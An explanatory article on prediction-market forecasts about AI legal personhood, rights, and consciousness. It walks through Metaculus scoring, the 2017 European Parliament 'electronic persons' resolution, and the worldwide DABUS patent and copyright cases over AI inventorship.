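# Metaculus forecasts on AI legal personhood, rights and inventorship

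## How Metaculus scores forecasts, and its 2017 question on AI personhood in Europe

Metaculus is a public website where volunteers forecast future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it, and its questions range from elections and epidemics to the first human landing on Mars. Since 2017 some questions have concerned the legal and moral standing of AI: whether a legislature or court will treat an AI system as a person, whether the law will give such systems rights or protect them from abuse, and when leading thinkers will hold that some AI is conscious. Few of these questions have been answered yet. One from January 2017, about the European Parliament, was answered within six weeks and shows how much a question's wording can matter.

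### How a question works

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly, unlike a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. On a yes/no question, each user moves a slider to a percentage and may change it until the question closes. The site publishes the median of these forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, as the community prediction.

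Every question has written resolution criteria that define what counts as each outcome. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because they set the terms on which forecasters agree to compete. Only the site's administrators can officially declare a question's outcome, which is called resolving it. They can resolve it as Yes or No, or as Ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts. Since April 2023 they can also annul a question if its wording turns out not to fit events. The background text on a question page normally does not affect the resolution, though Metaculus says administrators may need it to interpret some older questions.

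Then come the scores. Metaculus, in its *Scores FAQ*, defines two main ones, and both start from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The baseline score compares a forecast with knowing nothing, which on a yes/no question means saying 50%. If the question resolves Yes and the forecaster gave Yes a probability of p, then

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

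A forecast that gives the actual outcome a 50% probability scores 0, and one that gives it 100% would score 100. Each halving of the probability lowers the score by 100 points, so 25% scores −100 and 12.5% scores −200. Metaculus does not accept forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897. As of November 2023, the average score on yes/no questions was +13.

The score uses a logarithm so that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect +28 points by forecasting 80%, but only +21 by forecasting 90%, because the higher forecast loses many more points if the event doesn't happen.

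The peer score compares a forecast with those of the other people on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln G)

Here G is the geometric mean of the other forecasts: multiply all n of them together and take the nth root. Across all the forecasters on a question, peer scores add up to zero. (The base of the logarithm differs between the two formulas, which matters for the arithmetic below. In Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* the highest possible peer score on a yes/no question is 691, and that is what natural logarithms give for 99.9% against 0.1%.)

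Both scores are averages over every instant between a question's opening and its scheduled close. A forecast stands until the user changes it. Time before a user's first forecast counts as a score of 0, as does the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close.

### Five different things to forecast

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings are natural persons, while companies, associations and similar bodies are juridical persons. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit, with humans acting on its behalf and without anyone assuming it has feelings. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* explains that the European idea of an "electronic person" was a form of juridical personhood, closer to the legal status of a company than to human rights.

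Personhood is easy to confuse with having a single legal right or being protected from abuse. A legislature could give AI systems one right, such as a right not to be deleted without a hearing, and leave the rest of the law unchanged. Whether that counted as personhood would depend on the question's resolution criteria. A law could also protect AI systems from abuse without giving them any rights, just as a law against cruelty to dogs puts duties on people while the dog remains property.

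Inventorship, the legal status of having made an invention, is narrower still and is separate from owning the patent. It was the issue in the litigation over DABUS, an AI system that Stephen Thaler named as inventor in patent applications around the world. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings such as pleasure and pain, and is not a legal status. Philosophers, or even a government, could accept that an AI system is sentient without any statute changing.

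A forecaster can therefore consistently think one of these likely and another close to impossible. Companies have legal personality although they have no feelings, and dogs lack it although they do have feelings.

### The question and its scores

In January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament approved a report on robots by Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg. According to the committee's press release of 12 January, which FIAMC, a federation of Catholic medical associations, reposted as *Robots*, members supported considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots in the long term, to make clear who is responsible for damage. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* simplified this in its headline, and reported that the committee had passed the text easily and that the full Parliament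 would probably vote in February.

On 13 January, the day after the press release, Metaculus opened the question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* (2017). It closed on 1 February, about two weeks before the vote. Twenty-six people took part, and the final community prediction was 25%. The administrators resolved the question Yes on 23 February.

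Metaculus gives the community prediction a baseline score of −142.4 and a peer score of 16.5. Both are surprising at first. The baseline score is below the −100 that a steady 25% forecast earns when a question resolves Yes, and the peer score is positive even though the forecast was far on the wrong side of 50%.

Time averaging explains the baseline score. Setting 100 × (log₂ p + 1) equal to −142.4 gives log₂ p = −2.424, so a steady forecast of about 18.6% would have earned the recorded score. The community prediction ended at 25% but must have been lower for a good part of the 19 days, so the crowd was, if anything, more doubtful than its final figure suggests. If the prediction had spent half the period at 25%, it would have needed to average about 14% in the other half. Early resolution cannot explain the gap, since the question had been closed for three weeks when the administrators resolved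 it. A slow start cannot explain it either, because any hours before the first forecast would count as 0 and raise the score towards zero.

A peer score of 16.5 means that the community prediction was about 1.18 times the geometric mean of the individual forecasts (e to the power 0.165 is 1.18). If the community prediction was typically 18.6%, the geometric mean was nearer 16%. Ordinary disagreement is enough to produce this gap. For example, if three people forecast 5%, 20% and 40%, their median is 20%, but their geometric mean is just under 16% because the logarithm gives the 5% forecast so much weight. On a question that resolves Yes, that median would have a peer score of about +23 and still be badly wrong. Metaculus notes that aggregates usually score better than individual forecasters in this way. The community prediction was therefore less wrong than its average member, but the peer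 score doesn't measure whether it was right.

Metaculus ranked its users mainly by an older points system until late 2023 and calculated baseline and peer scores for old questions afterwards, so forecasters in 2017 were not competing on those scores. It also warns against reading much into the score on any single question. That warning is fair here, because events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four.

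### What the Parliament passed

The Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017 by a margin of more than three to one, though sources differ on the exact count. The European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while Parcel and Postal Technology International, a trade magazine, gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions.

The resolution asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, which the Parliament can do under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The vote itself could not have made a robot a legal person. On the day of the vote, DW's *Ethical standards for robotics* (2017) described it as a call on the Commission to come up with rules.

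In paragraph 59 of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when assessing a future liability law, and gave six examples. The first five are compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for owners and makers who pay into such a fund, the choice between one general fund and separate funds for each kind of robot, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth and last, for "the long run", is a specific legal status for robots, under which at least the most advanced autonomous ones might become electronic persons, themselves liable for the harm they do.

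All six addressed members' worry that some victims might not be compensated. Existing law could hold a manufacturer, owner or user liable for harm they might have foreseen, but if a robot learned and made its own decisions, a victim might find no such human to sue. An electronic person could be made to pay instead. The text mentions no right to life or liberty for robots, and in paragraph 56 members wrote that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

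Given this text, the Metaculus title can be read in two ways. It could refer literally to rules that grant personhood, and the Parliament passed none. It could also refer to the package that newspapers were then describing as robot personhood, which passed comfortably. The title alone does not show which meaning should apply, and the phrase "among other provisions" does not help much. The question's Yes outcome is not evidence that any AI system acquired a legal status in February 2017.

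The forecasters gave Yes a 25% chance, and their forecasts were scored against the administrators' resolution of Yes. A reader could fairly say that they got the question wrong but were right that the vote would probably not give robots legal personality in Europe, although 25% was too high a chance for that outcome. The median doesn't show whether they understood the law, because a user who expected the Parliament to reject the whole report would have entered a low number, and so would one who expected it to pass a report that granted nothing. A user who had read only that the committee passed the text easily, and who took the question to be about the whole package, had good reason to go well above 50%.

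### The open letter and the refusals of 2020

Alarmed by the request, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against electronic personhood in March 2018 (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). She wrote it then because the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she told potential signatories that the communication might include legal personality for autonomous robots. By mid-April, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that they called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warned that it could breach human rights. The number of signatories later reached 220.

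The signatories rejected each existing legal model that a robot's status might copy: the natural person, the juridical person (such as a company) and the trust. Their argument against the company model, which UP' Magazine published in translation, matters most because that model was the closest to what the Parliament had described. They argued that a juridical person requires natural persons to represent and direct it, and that a robot acting on its own would have none. This objection is strong against a robot that runs its own affairs, but weaker against one with a human manager and an insurance policy, which the law could treat much as it treats a small firm.

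By October 2020 the European Parliament no longer wanted legal personality for AI, an idea it had raised in 2017. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm from such a system can nearly always be traced to someone who built it, deployed it or interfered with it. The recitals of the attached draft regulation say that any change in the law should start by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Parliament's record of the vote shows 626 in favour, 25 against and 40 abstentions. A resolution on intellectual property, adopted the same day by 612 votes to 66, rejected legal personality for AI because of its effect on the incentives of human creators. Like the 2017 text, these texts were not binding.

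The legal scholars Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert thought this a mistake. In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020), they proposed a third category beside natural and juridical persons, a "digital person" that would closely resemble a company. They rejected the remark about conscience because companies have no conscience either, yet the law treats them as persons. That also answers an earlier objection, quoted in Out-Law News's report on the 2017 resolution, that it would be wrong to give the status of a person to something neither living nor conscious. They saw the position on intellectual property as plain protectionism, which in their view never protects anyone for long.

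Their main argument is that making an AI system a legal person would give anyone it injured one identifiable, local defendant. An AI product may involve developers, suppliers and operators in several countries, tied together by contracts that consumers never see, so finding the one at fault takes lawyers and technical experts. Tax, employment and criminal law could each have their own rules for digital persons, as they do for companies. The two scholars admitted that the change would bring a period of legal uncertainty, and that firms might use the new status to shed liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations. They accepted that the law should perhaps not offer it in such cases.

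The Parliament's 2020 plan addressed the problem of the missing defendant without creating a new kind of person. If an AI system had several operators, each would be liable to the victim for the whole loss, and they would settle the shares among themselves afterwards. Operators of high-risk systems would also have to carry insurance. Papakonstantinou and de Hert do not explain where a digital person's money would come from. Being able to find a defendant does little for the victim if the defendant cannot pay. The members who wrote the 2017 list seem to have understood this, since they put the insurance and the funds ahead of the electronic person.

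## The DABUS patent cases, 2018 to 2026, as a test of forecasts on AI inventorship

Unlike the European debate on electronic persons, the narrower question of whether a patent can name an AI system as its inventor has reached the courts. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, began applying for patents on two products that he said his AI system DABUS had invented without him. Patent offices had to accept or refuse his applications, and courts had to give reasons for their rulings, so the results show how forecasting questions on AI inventorship would have resolved under different wordings.

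### What Thaler asked for

The first product is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges. The pattern lets containers lock together and improves grip and heat transfer. The second is an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in a fractal rhythm meant to stand out from other lights. Fortune (2023) gives the system's full name as "Device for Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", but the cases did not depend on whether DABUS has feelings.

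Thaler filed the container application in Britain on 17 October 2018 and the beacon application three weeks later. The law professor Ryan Abbott and a group of patent attorneys ran the campaign as the Artificial Inventor Project. They started in Britain because its patent office could check whether the inventions were new, non-obvious and useful before asking who had made them. Both inventions passed that preliminary check, and in July 2019 Thaler named DABUS as the inventor. The project eventually filed in 18 jurisdictions, counting the European Patent Office (EPO) as one.

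Thaler wanted patent offices to record DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner. The project accepts that DABUS is not a legal person and cannot own anything, so winning would not have given DABUS personhood or any rights. Most human inventors don't own their patents either, because they work for companies that do.

The project first argued that applicants should be candid about who or what made an invention. Thaler maintained that he had not devised either product, and in the United States and Canada a false statement about inventorship can be a crime. The project also thought that letting people take credit for a machine's work was unfair to real inventors. Its second argument was that a firm that cannot patent what its AI finds may keep the finding secret or never develop it. Most of the cost of a new drug is in clinical testing rather than discovery, so the company needs a patent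 whether a chemist or a computer found the molecule.

Neither argument covers how the right to a patent would pass from DABUS to Thaler. DABUS could not sign an invention over to him, as an employee can to an employer, because it has no legal capacity. Thaler relied instead on accession, the property rule that the owner of a tree also owns its fruit. He argued that the owner of an AI system likewise owns what it invents.

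### The American and British refusals

The US Patent and Trademark Office refused Thaler's applications on the basis of wording in several parts of the Patent Act, as Foley & Lardner (2022) noted. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and in August 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that "individual" means a human being. In his petition to the Supreme Court, quoted by Fed Circuit Blog, Thaler argued that only DABUS could meet this definition, because nobody disputed that it had conceived the inventions without specific human guidance. The Court declined to hear the case on 24 April 2023, according to Mallesons' *DABUS dismissed again!*. This left the Federal Circuit's ruling in force, but the Supreme Court did not rule on whether an AI can be an inventor.

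British law requires patent applicants to name the person they believe is the inventor and, if that is someone else, to explain how they acquired the right to the patent. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously in December 2023 that Thaler had done neither, because DABUS was not a person and owning the machine did not entitle him to its inventions. Thaler had argued that he owned them by accession, the rule that gives the owner of a cow its calf. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, this argument failed because the rule does not cover intangible property such as inventions.

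Lord Kitchin, who gave the Supreme Court's reasons, stressed that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the inventions. The patent office had no power to check Thaler's account, so the courts assumed it was true. *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), a later High Court judgment, quotes these remarks. Because nobody tested his account, the cases are poor evidence of what AI could invent in 2018. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

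### Naming Thaler instead

Two days after that ruling, on 22 December 2023, Thaler sent the British office and the EPO new forms naming himself as the inventor. In an attached note, he explained that DABUS had conceived the invention and recognised it as new, and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

Michael Tappin, the deputy judge who heard the British appeal, held in September 2025 that this statement of inventorship was "obviously defective", because Thaler's own note identified DABUS as the deviser. Thaler complained that the law was punishing him for being open. Tappin accepted that an applicant who kept quiet about the AI would have met no objection, but said that any duty to disclose an AI's role was not a matter for him. The patent office's barrister had told the Supreme Court that the office would not have objected to a form naming only Thaler, because it does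 not check such claims.

The European Patent Office's appeal board reached a similar result on 5 February 2026 in *Designation of inventor/DABUS*. It held that an inventor must have legal capacity, which excludes a machine. It also held that a human can qualify as the inventor of something an AI system has generated, since developing it will have taken some human input. Thaler lost because his form and his note contradicted each other. The examiners had twice invited him to file a new version in 2024, but he declined. In January 2026 he offered a form with only his name on it, which the board refused to admit so late.

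German judges were more accommodating. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court still required a human inventor, but any human contribution that significantly influenced the overall result was enough, whatever its type or intensity. It rejected a version stating that DABUS had created the invention, because that cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor.

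In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court likewise found that Thaler was the inventor. He had helped to supply the data and train the system, and he had recognised the output as an invention. That last finding is hard to reconcile with the note he sent to the other offices, which said that DABUS had recognised the invention.

In British patent law, the inventor is the person who actually devised the invention, and in American law it is the person who conceived it. The German and Swiss rulings allow more indirect contributions. The same facts can therefore lead to a patent in Germany and a refusal in Britain, even though both countries require a human inventor.

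### Outcomes

This table follows the project's list of 6 March 2026, with some dates from the EPO and British decisions.

| Jurisdiction | Main decisions | AI accepted as inventor? | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office issued a patent in 2021 | Yes | Patent issued |
| Australia | Federal Court judge accepted DABUS in 2021; larger bench reversed this on 13 April 2022 | Only until the reversal | Final refusal |
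| United States | Federal Circuit refused on 5 August 2022; Supreme Court declined review on 24 April 2023 | No | Final refusal |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court refused on 20 December 2023; High Court refused again on 1 September 2025 | No | Final refusal |
| European Patent Office | Appeal boards refused in December 2021 and on 5 February 2026 | No | Final refusal of these applications |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice accepted Thaler as inventor on 11 June 2024 | No | Back with the patent office; a utility model (a lesser right) issued in 2022 |
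| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court accepted Thaler as inventor on 26 June 2025 | No | Patent office did not appeal |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court refused on 30 January 2025 | No | Final refusal |
| Israel, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia | Refusals, in Saudi Arabia after an initial acceptance | No | Final refusals |
| Canada | Commissioner of Patents refused in 2025 | No | Appeal pending |
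| South Korea | Seoul High Court refused on 16 May 2024 | No | Appeal pending |
| New Zealand | High Court refused on 17 March 2023 | No | Thaler has permission to appeal |
| China, Brazil | Patent offices refused | No | Appeals pending |
| India, Singapore | None yet | Undecided | Awaiting examination |

The project lists Germany and Switzerland beside South Africa as successes. Thaler did get patents in Germany and Switzerland, but with himself as the inventor. Only the South African patent names DABUS as the inventor. The South African patent office checks an application's paperwork but doesn't examine whether the invention is new or non-obvious. The project replies that inventorship is a matter of paperwork, so the office did consider it. MoFo Tech cautioned at the time that the success in South Africa "could be premature".

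A few cases have progressed since March. Just Patent Law (2026) reported in May that Thaler already had another divisional application (one split off from an earlier filing) at the EPO. A divisional that names only him as inventor might succeed, given what the board wrote about human inventors. In Canada, Thaler wants the Federal Court to declare that DABUS is an inventor and that he owns what it creates. According to Mondaq, the Patent Appeal Board had found that this would be a "radical departure" from the meaning of the legislation. Thaler argues that the word "inventor" should keep pace with technology. Bennett Jones, a Canadian law firm, expected a hearing in the second half of 2026.

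### How different questions would have resolved

Web searches found no Metaculus question on patent inventorship, so there is no crowd forecast to compare with the table. The outcomes still show how hypothetical questions would have resolved. If someone had asked in early 2020 whether any patent office would issue a patent naming an AI as inventor by the end of 2025, the question would have resolved Yes in 2021, when South Africa issued one.

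A question on whether any court would accept AI inventorship would also have resolved Yes a week later in 2021, when Justice Beach ruled for Thaler in Australia. The reversal in April 2022 would have changed the answer to No only if the resolution criteria required the ruling to stand on the closing date. Australia's High Court later refused to hear Thaler's appeal, as Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reported.

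By March 2026 no country's highest court had upheld AI inventorship, but a loosely worded forecasting question could still have resolved yes. For example, "Will a top court allow a patent application for an AI-generated invention?" fits the 2024 German ruling fairly well, even though that court required a human inventor.

A steady 5% forecast earns a baseline score of about −332 if the question resolves Yes and +93 if it resolves No. Early resolution would shrink the loss. A forecaster who sensibly believed throughout that serious patent systems would not accept an AI inventor could therefore score very badly on the patent-office question and well on the top-court question.

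The word "any" accounts for much of the difference. If each of 18 offices had a 5% chance of saying yes, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one yes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The true figure was probably lower because the decisions were not really independent. The EPO board, for example, cited rulings from Germany, Britain, New Zealand, the United States, South Korea, Australia and Switzerland. Even so, a forecaster who considered only Washington, London and Munich would have given too low a probability.

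The closest Metaculus question to AI inventorship is *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, which asks about articles in the journal *Annals of Mathematics*. In a snapshot from January 2025, it had 29 forecasters and a median date of 3 May 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2025 to February 2037. That date is no guide to patents, because a journal's editors can choose whom to list as an author, while a patent office has to follow a statute.

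### The copyright case and a failed forecast

Thaler brought a parallel case over a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he said his AI had made on its own. He applied to register the copyright in 2018 with the AI as the author, and the US Copyright Office refused in 2022. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023 and an appeals court did so in 2025. (Sources disagree about which system made the picture. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls it DABUS, while the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *There’s a good chance the Supreme Court grants cert* (2026) calls it the Creativity Machine.)

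In October 2025 Thaler asked the Supreme Court to review Thaler v. Perlmutter. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025) reported that his petition compared AI to photography, which the Court had ruled eligible for copyright in 1884.

On 13 February 2026 ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which had previously argued against the Copyright Office's position, put the odds of Supreme Court review of the copyright case at "better than even". The post gave five reasons: the Court had asked for a government response, which it had not requested in the patent case; the question mattered nationally; the Court had room in its calendar; a conservative group had filed a supporting brief; and the Copyright Office's position was open to doubt. The post acknowledged that predicting the Court was "a bit of a fool's errand".

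Two weeks later, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Supreme Court could take up its first AI case* (2026) called the chances of the Court hearing the case "very high". Its new reason was that copyright law is less clear than patent law about whether the creator must be human. The Patent Act refers to inventors as "individuals", whereas the Copyright Act treats a company as the author of work its employees do for it. The Court refused to hear the case on 2 March, three days after the post.

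The legal comparison was reasonable but not new, since both statutes had always read that way. The only listed fact that had changed was the number of cases the Court had already accepted for its next term, and its rise from two to three was slight evidence against the forecast. The post also did not start from a base rate. The Supreme Court rejects the great majority of petitions, and, as the blogger acknowledged, a single justice can request a response. The blogger gave no percentage, so the forecast cannot be scored exactly. If "very high" meant 85%, its baseline score would have been about −174.

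India's Copyright Office considered the same picture in 2026. The registrar refused to enter DABUS as the author, Thyagarajan reported that August in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. Indian law treats the person who causes a computer-generated work to be made as its author, and the registrar decided that this person was Thaler. The registrar rejected a comparison with companies and Hindu idols, which can be juridical persons in India, because no law gives DABUS that status. Indian patent law also still required a human inventor in September 2026, according to Singh, Sareen and Joshi in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*.

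### Current American guidance

Most people who invent with AI want to know whether they can name themselves as the inventor, and do not want to name the AI. The USPTO published guidance on this question in February 2024 and withdrew all of it in November 2025.

The 2024 guidance used the Pannu factors, which American courts apply to decide whether someone contributed enough to count as a joint inventor. A person who had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI could qualify as an inventor. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (USPTO, 2025) applies those factors only when two or more people work together, because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. It compares AI to laboratory equipment. When one person works with an AI system, the test is whether that person conceived the invention, which means having "a definite and permanent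 idea" of the complete, working invention rather than a general goal.

This looks stricter than asking for a significant contribution, but Rich and Borella (2025) expect examiners to be more generous. They attribute the change to a new administration rather than any change in the law, and report that the USPTO is telling examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. The office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. If an application names an AI system as an inventor, examiners should reject every claim in it. A US applicant also cannot rely on the earlier filing date of a foreign application that names an AI as its only inventor.

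A patent approved by an examiner may still fail in court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, noted in November 2026 that the US patent office's guidance does not bind judges and that none had yet addressed its approach. Companies accused of infringement may argue that a patent is invalid because an AI system, not a human, conceived the invention. A single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent. The firm advised keeping the prompts as evidence. A scientist who gave an AI system genetic data from particular cancer patients and told it which genes to look for could show that it was carrying out instructions. A scientist who asked it to find any possible therapy in all available cancer data would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

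## Forecasts of AI rights, personhood and consciousness, 2020 to 2026

Patent offices ruled on most of Thaler's applications within a few years, but Metaculus's main questions about the status of AI stay open until 2030 or much later. Those forecasts cannot be scored yet, though they can be checked against each other and against a few related questions that have resolved.

### Rights or protection in the United States before 2035

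The question with the most participants is Metaculus' *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, which counts events "anywhere in the United States" up to the end of 2034. On 27 December 2024 it had 213 forecasters and a community prediction of 22%, with the middle half of forecasts between 12% and 35%. By 19 October 2025 about 1,300 people had taken part and the prediction was 15%. It was 13% on 12 November and 15% again on 17 November, the latest figure available.

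The title sets a fairly low bar. Either rights or protection would be enough, and "anywhere in the United States" seems to include a single state, perhaps even a city. Protection is probably easier to achieve. Prosecutors can already charge someone who smashes a delivery robot with damaging its owner's property, and a state could raise the penalty for attacking robots even if no one believed that robots suffer. It is unclear from the title whether such a law would count as protecting AI "from abuse". A forecaster who thinks it would count should give a much higher probability than one who has in mind something like the laws against cruelty to animals.

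Part of the fall from 22% is simply due to the calendar, since a year in which nothing happens leaves less time for a Yes. Suppose the chance of a Yes is the same in every year, and call it h. A 22% chance over ten years means that

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.78

which gives an h of about 2.5% a year. By mid-November 2025 there were 9.1 years left, and 2.5% a year over 9.1 years comes to about 20%. Passing time alone would therefore have taken the forecast from 22% to 20%. A forecast of 13% implies only 1.5% a year, and one of 15% about 1.8%, so the yearly chance that forecasters had in mind fell by roughly a third. The assumption of a constant rate is, if anything, generous to the calendar. If most of the chance lies in the early 2030s, when AI systems will be more capable, a quiet 2025 should hardly have moved the forecast at all.

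The median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. About five in six of the people who had forecast by November 2025 joined after the December 2024 snapshot, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newcomers could have set the median almost by themselves. A quarter of the December 2024 forecasts were already at 12% or lower, so newcomers who resembled that sceptical quarter could have lowered the median without any new argument or event. Checking whether people also changed their minds would require knowing how the original 213 forecasters revised their forecasts during 2025, if they did.

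Metaculus listed the same question at 33% on a page from late 2024, probably mid-November, judging by the news stories beside it. If so, the forecast fell 11 percentage points to 22% in about six weeks, more than it fell in the whole of the following year.

State laws that deny AI personhood are one possible reason for the fall. Idaho and Utah have such laws, although *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, points out that both states treat corporations as legal persons. But a state with such a law could still protect AI systems from abuse, and the law has no effect on what other states do.

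### The same question for play money

Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money, has a market with the same title. The price was 36% on both 19 April and 9 May 2026, according to the list of related markets beside Manifold's *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person*. With less than nine years left, 36% works out at about 5% a year, over three times the rate implied by Metaculus's 13%.

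Manifold's forecasts on this point are consistent with each other. At 5% a year, the chance of rights or protection before 2050 would be about 70%, and Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty*, which asks about the United States before 2050, stood at 73% in both May 2025 and May 2026. That market's written criteria count only actions by the federal government or a state, so a city ordinance would apparently not be enough. At Metaculus's rate of 1.5% a year, the chance before 2050 would be only about 30%.

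Other prices on the same list are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 traders gave a 35% chance that some country's government would legally recognise an AI as a "person" deserving some rights before 2029. They gave only a 22% chance that any country would grant an AI legal personhood by the end of 2030, two years later. It is hard to see how a government could do the first without the second, unless the markets' detailed rules differ a great deal. In a busy market, traders would have sold the first and bought the second until the gap closed. These markets have few traders (the one on cruelty had 21 in May 2025), and someone who thinks 36% is too high may have to tie up play money until 2035 to profit. The Manifold price is therefore a poor reason to move far from Metaculus's figure, though it does show that forecasters don't all agree on 13%.

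### Becoming a natural person

Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023) is a much more demanding question. On 13 March 2025, the median forecast among its 26 forecasters was October 2050, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2041 to January 2067. The forecasters gave a 22% chance that this would not happen before 2070.

This question resolves Yes only if American law puts an artificial entity in the same category as human beings, who are natural persons. Natural persons have rights that a juridical person such as a company lacks, including the rights to vote and marry. If Congress let AI systems hold property and be sued, as companies can, it would make them juridical persons, and the question would remain open. The European Parliament's electronic persons would not have counted either. A legislature could solve a practical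 problem, such as who pays when an autonomous system causes harm, without making AI systems natural persons.

Manifold's question *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person?* counts both natural and juridical persons. A ruling by any American court is enough, even if a higher court later overturns it. A new legal category of "AI persons" would also count if they had most of the rights of other legal persons, such as making contracts, suing and owning property. This condition is far easier to meet than the Metaculus one, yet in spring 2026 the Manifold market's date was also 2050. A court that recognised an AI as a natural person would satisfy the Manifold question too, so the Metaculus date ought to be later, probably much later.

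Metaculus's own forecasts are in similar tension. An AI system that was a natural person would certainly have legal rights, so the chance of AI having rights somewhere in the country by October 2050 must be at least as high as the chance of its being a natural person by then, which the 26 forecasters put at 50%. The chance of AI having rights before 2035 is 13%, or about 1.5% a year, and the yearly chance would have to rise to about 3.4% afterwards to reach 50% by October 2050. That is possible if AI systems change enough, but a 50% chance of rights would leave no room for the many ways an AI could get a right or some protection without becoming a natural person, and those should make up most of the probability.

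The most likely explanation is that some of the 26 forecasters read "natural person" as "legal person". Forecasters who did not expect the event in their lifetimes may also have found it easier to pick a date in the 2050s than to put most of their probability beyond 2070. A median of October 2050 is too early for what the title literally describes.

### Two philosophers and the first AGI

In November 2023 the Metaculus user will_aldred posted *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (2023). Long is a philosopher who specialises in whether AI systems could be conscious, meaning that they have subjective experiences. The same user's *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (2023) is about the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes in the brain come with experience. On 8 November 2025 the community prediction was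 61% for Long, from 28 forecasters, and 57% for Chalmers, from 18.

Compared with the 13% to 15% for rights or protection before 2035, these figures suggest that forecasters expect belief in conscious AI to come well before legal rights or protection. That order is plausible because a philosopher can change their mind quickly, while a statute needs a majority. The deadline for the philosophers is also five years earlier. However, the comparison is weak evidence of what forecasters think.

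A year earlier, however, the forecast about belief was higher than the one about law for Chalmers but lower for Long. In late 2024, rights or protection stood at 33%, the Chalmers question at 57% and will_aldred's question about Long at 25%. Long's figure rose to 60% by October 2025, but in a crowd of 28, a few forecasters can cause a change that large. The Chalmers forecast was 57% from 18 forecasters in both late 2024 and November 2025, so probably hardly anyone had updated it during a year of rapid change in AI.

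The crowds also differ, and the questions are about two people who have thought about conscious AI far more than most. Even if both came to believe in it, most philosophers might not, let alone most legislators.

Experts are more cautious about whether digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) will exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle, but the group put the chance of their existing at 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100.

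A 20% chance of conscious AI and a 57% chance that Chalmers will believe in it are consistent only if he would often be mistaken. Even if he were certain to recognise conscious AI whenever it existed, he would need a 46% chance of believing in it when it did not, because 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.46 is about 0.57. The figure for Long is 51%. Few forecasters are likely to expect two specialists to be wrong that often. They probably either think conscious AI is more likely than the surveyed experts do, or take "believe" to mean something weaker than a firm conviction, such as thinking it more likely than not that some AI system has experiences.

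*Will one of the first AGI claim to be conscious?* (isinlor, 2020) has a larger crowd, with 236 forecasters and a forecast of 64% on 8 November 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The question can resolve yes without anyone believing the system's claim. A language model trained on human writing will readily produce sentences about its own feelings if its developers let it, but they can also train it to deny having any. The 64% is therefore mostly a forecast of how a company will train and present its product, and it provides little information about consciousness or the law.

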